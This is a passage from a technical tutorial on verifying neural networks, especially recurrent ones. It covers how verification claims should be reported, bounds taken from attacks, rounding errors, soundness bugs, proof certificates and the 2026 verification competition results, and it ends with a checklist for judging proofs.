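For a control loop, the method should preserve the dependencies between the state, the controller's output and the controller's memory. If the system has only a few state variables, splitting their initial ranges is a simple first step. For a recurrent controller, the mixed-integer encoding of Hosseini and colleagues has the most experimental support over about ten steps, and their invariant search can sometimes extend the proof to unlimited time.

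Jacoby and colleagues, Tran and colleagues, and Zhang and Xu all tested ReLU networks. For an LSTM, we could propose a box of hidden and cell states and use a verifier such as GenBaB to check that every step starting in the box also ends in it. The query would contain only one copy of the cell, which avoids the build-up of error that makes long LSTM sequences hard to verify. However, the box might have to be large for this check to succeed.

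## Checking and comparing verification results

A verifier gives one answer per property, and papers usually summarize hundreds of these answers as a percentage. To judge a claim such as "84% verified", we need to know what the verifier checked, what happened to the other 16%, and whether the proofs are correct.

### What a claim has to state

- The exact network file. Two files can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, ReluSplitter, that rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same.
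- The input region, including the clean inputs, the norm, the radius and its units. A radius of 1 is tiny if pixels run from 0 to 255 and covers everything if they run from 0 to 1.
- The perturbation model. For a recurrent network, this means the sequence length, which time steps may change, and whether each step has its own limit or all share a budget.
- The time limit and the hardware.
- The arithmetic, meaning 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and whether the verifier allows for rounding.
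- The number of properties proved, refuted and left unknown.

Unknown cases can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues list results for two CIFAR-10 classifiers of different widths, each tested on 10,000 images with perturbations of up to 2/255 and a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of the images on the narrower network and 60.28% on the wider one, and timed out on 6.58% and 14.33%, respectively. The narrower network has the higher certified percentage, but if all the timed-out images are in fact robust, the totals are 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network is more robust.

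### Attack-based upper limits

If an attack breaks 8 of 100 images, a sound verifier can certify at most the other 92. The number of robust images therefore lies between the number certified and the number the attack fails to break. On the seven-step MNIST LSTM discussed earlier, GenBaB certified 84 images and the attack failed to break 98, so between 84 and 98 are robust and 14 are undecided.

Shi and colleagues used this limit to check published results on the first 100 MNIST test images. One network had nine layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, and each pixel could change by up to 0.015. Wu and colleagues had reported in 2022 that a version of the verifier Marabou certified 96 images. The attack succeeded on all but 92 of the 100, so at least four of the 96 certifications must be wrong. No other verifier in the comparison certified more than 62.

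A verifier can make errors even when its total is below the limit. The same version of Marabou certified 75 images on another network where the limit was 99, but an attack could still break some of those 75. Comparing the results image by image is better, because a single image that is both "proved" and broken exposes an error.

The limit also depends on the strength of the attack. For a sequence, the attack should be able to change every time step that the property allows it to change, or the limit will be too high.

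### How correct counts can mislead

Researchers often remove easy cases from a benchmark so that it separates strong verifiers from weak ones. On the filtered CIFAR-10 images that Shi and colleagues used, plain CROWN scores zero because the filter removed every image it could verify. Suppose simple bounds certify 700 of 1,000 images and an attack breaks 150. If splitting then certifies 60 of the remaining 150, the benchmark result is 40%, but 76% of the original images are certified. To convert one figure to the other, we need to know how many images each step removed.

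A 2026 competition benchmark shows how much the selection of properties can affect a verifier's score. It uses six image classifiers for which α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark takes ten properties per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken over 100 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled only 63% of the selected properties. The time limit was also shorter, averaging six minutes, but the selection alone would have lowered the score.

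Training can make a verifier look better too. α,β-CROWN timed out on only 1.34% of the images for one of these six networks, which was trained for perturbations of up to 8/255. The network classified 57.19% of the clean images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.49%. The low timeout rate means that most properties were easy to settle, and many of them were false. A claim about a network trained for certification should therefore include the network's accuracy on clean inputs, and we shouldn't expect the same verifier to do as well on a network with ordinary training.

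Average running times are misleading when verifiers prove different sets of properties. Suppose verifier A proves 50 easy properties in 1 second each and no others. Verifier B proves the same 50 just as fast, then proves 30 harder ones in 100 seconds each. B's average is about 38 seconds, although it was never slower than A on a property that both proved. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting the number of properties verified within each time limit. It is also fair to compare times only on properties that both verifiers proved and report the rest separately.

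Lin and Hong tested each sample at the radius where its proof without splitting first failed, so their recovery counts are not success rates at a given radius. The counts also exclude samples that passed at every tested radius without splitting. On the one-step LSTM with 32 units, 34 samples passed this way, and splitting recovered 14 of the other 16. Lin and Hong also kept samples that the network misclassifies, so some of their proofs may guarantee that a wrong answer stays the same.

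### Rounding errors

Most proofs of soundness assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The sum 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 is zero, yet 64-bit arithmetic gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. A verifier that computed a lower bound this way would get a positive value and report the property as proved. The order of operations also changes the result. Starting with 0.2 − 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Rounding errors are generally much larger with 32-bit numbers, which carry only about seven significant digits.

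A verifier can protect its bounds from rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always stays between them. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. But the deployed network also rounds, and its outputs may vary slightly with the hardware and software. A proof about the exact function therefore doesn't guarantee the same result for the deployed network if the proved margin is tiny.

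Recurrent networks feed rounded hidden states back into later steps, so rounding errors may grow with the length of the sequence. A quick test is to run many sequences in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and compare the margins. If the margins often differ by 0.00001, a proved margin of 0.000001 is too small to rely on. The test gives no guarantee, since the margins may differ by more on other sequences.

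Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. The competition used to accept counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. This enlarged the region, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the enlarged one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output misses the required value by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against tools that proved the property.

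### Bugs and planted counterexamples

Rounding errors matter mainly when margins are small, but a programming error can produce a false proof at any margin. *SoundnessBench*, the collection of networks with planted counterexamples described earlier, is designed to find such errors. Zhou and colleagues mixed the planted failures with ordinary instances so that a developer couldn't pass by never reporting a proof on these networks. They ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. The table shows the number of false proofs.

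| Network and number of planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN: neuron splits, input splits | NeuralSAT: neuron splits, input splits | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, larger perturbation: 9 | 9, 6 | 9, 3 | 0 |
| Average pooling, smaller perturbation: 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Tanh: 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, one input channel: 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, three input channels: 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |

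None of these tools gave a false proof on the other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs on any network, though neither could run on the vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA, for computing bounds. The library assumed that the windows in an average-pooling layer never overlap, and silently returned wrong bounds when they did. The developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Anyone who had used one of these verifiers to confirm the other would have found that they agreed. For a real second opinion, the two tools should compute their bounds with separate code.

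The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver. Marabou's 2023 version also reported proofs for every property in that year's vision-transformer benchmark, which later turned out to be unsound. No participant had a counterexample to any of the properties, so nothing contradicted the proofs at the time.

*SoundnessBench* contains no recurrent networks, but small ones are easy to make, such as the two-unit network from the section on perturbations. With an output of a₂ − 1.3, its margin falls to −0.2 at (0.5, 1.6), so a verifier that reports a positive margin over the whole region has a bug. With an output of a₂ − 1, the margin is positive over the whole region. To test the bounding code, we should switch off the verifier's built-in attack, which might otherwise find the counterexample first. This network has no gates,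 so an LSTM verifier needs further tests with products, preferably over several time steps.

Another check, which works on any network, is to run the network on many inputs from the region and confirm that every pre-activation lies within the verifier's intermediate bounds at every time step. For an LSTM, the check should also cover the cell states and gate products. A value clearly outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong. When the bounds belong to a subproblem, the test inputs must also satisfy its splits. The verifier ACT includes a check that compares sampled runs with its computed bounds.

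### Proof certificates

Counterexamples are already checkable, and a verifier can make its proofs checkable too by saving a certificate, a record that a separate and much simpler program can follow.

For the worked example with F = a₂ − 1, the certificate could be very short, recording the split on a₁ and, for the active case, the lower slope of 1/2 for b₁, which gave the bounds of 0.6 and 0.1 earlier. The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every s, that each line lies on the correct side of its ReLU, and that the arithmetic is right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the slope.

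For a larger network, the certificate would contain the tree of splits and, for each final case, the slopes and multipliers that make the bound positive. It would also have to justify the intermediate bounds. Rounding in the original search doesn't make the bound unsound, because any slope between 0 and 1 and any nonnegative multiplier gives a sound bound. The checker can treat the saved numbers as exact fractions and recompute the bound without rounding. If the result is still positive, the proof holds even if the verifier that produced it has bugs.

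The main drawback of a certificate is its size, since a search with 100,000 final cases needs 100,000 entries. LSTM results are also harder to check because the checker must confirm that each line or plane stays on the correct side of a curved function, which requires rigorous bounds on tanh and the sigmoid as well as exact fractions. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing proof-producing methods each work only with a particular verifier, so they can't check the results of most others. A certificate also doesn't establish that the network file and input region were the right ones.

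### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs participants' tools on the same problems each year. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover 13 tools, with 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones.

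In 2026, the organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect result lost 150, and an unknown or a timeout scored zero. There was no bonus for speed. If tools disagreed, the one reporting a counterexample had to produce a valid one. The best total on each benchmark became 100 and the other totals scaled with it, so the highest possible score in the regular track was 2,400. These are the results for the six leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and linear bounds but never splits:

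| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the track's 3,373 properties. It also won the extended track with the maximum of 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

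SuperSimple helps show which benchmarks still need branch and bound. It settled 149 of 150 properties on a malware-classification benchmark, so a high score there means little. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark whose proposers had removed every property that plain CROWN could prove, SuperSimple proved none of the 200 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

The ranking is a poor guide to soundness. NeuralSAT came fourth despite 94 incorrect results, because 86 of them were on one benchmark, where a negative total counted as zero. Incorrect results include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer says a late bug in writing out counterexamples contributed to them.

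Some tools can score points for proofs they have not produced. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and reports a property as true if it finds none. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". It still earned full marks on one benchmark, where 59 of the 60 properties were true.

The vision-transformer benchmark has the same weakness as in 2023. Its proposers removed every property that a strong attack could refute, so there are no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the next-best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The competition's 2026 version of *SoundnessBench* couldn't test these results either, because it didn't include a vision transformer. ACT may use a much better method, but it also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs need an independent check, and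 running ACT on the transformers in the original *SoundnessBench* would be a good start.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a recurrent network. They do not describe four new benchmarks in the extended track, two of which are variants of the feedforward ACAS Xu problems. Of the described benchmarks, the closest to a recurrent one uses convolutional networks that take windows of aircraft sensor data as input. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV can all verify recurrent networks, but their scores don't measure how well they do it.

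### A checklist for recurrent networks

| What we find | What to do |
|---|---|
| An input within the limits at every time step gives a wrong answer on the deployed network | Reject the claim for that property |
| An attack breaks an input that the verifier reports as proved | Reject the proof, and distrust the tool's other proofs on similar networks until someone finds the cause |
| A value from a real run lies clearly outside the verifier's bounds | Reject the proof and report the bug |
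| The "proof" rests on sampling or gives only a probability | Reject it as a proof, though it may still be useful as a test |
| The proof covers one-step perturbations or short sequences, but the network will face more | Rerun with the right region and length |
| The proved margin is close to the rounding differences | Rerun with outward rounding or check a certificate in exact arithmetic |
| The answer is unknown | Rerun with more time or tighter bounds, and count it as neither proved nor refuted until then |
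| The claim states everything listed at the start of this section, the region fits the intended use, and the tool passes tests on small recurrent networks with the same kind of cell | Accept if the margin is comfortable and a strong attack fails, preferably with a certificate or a proof from a tool with separate bounding code |
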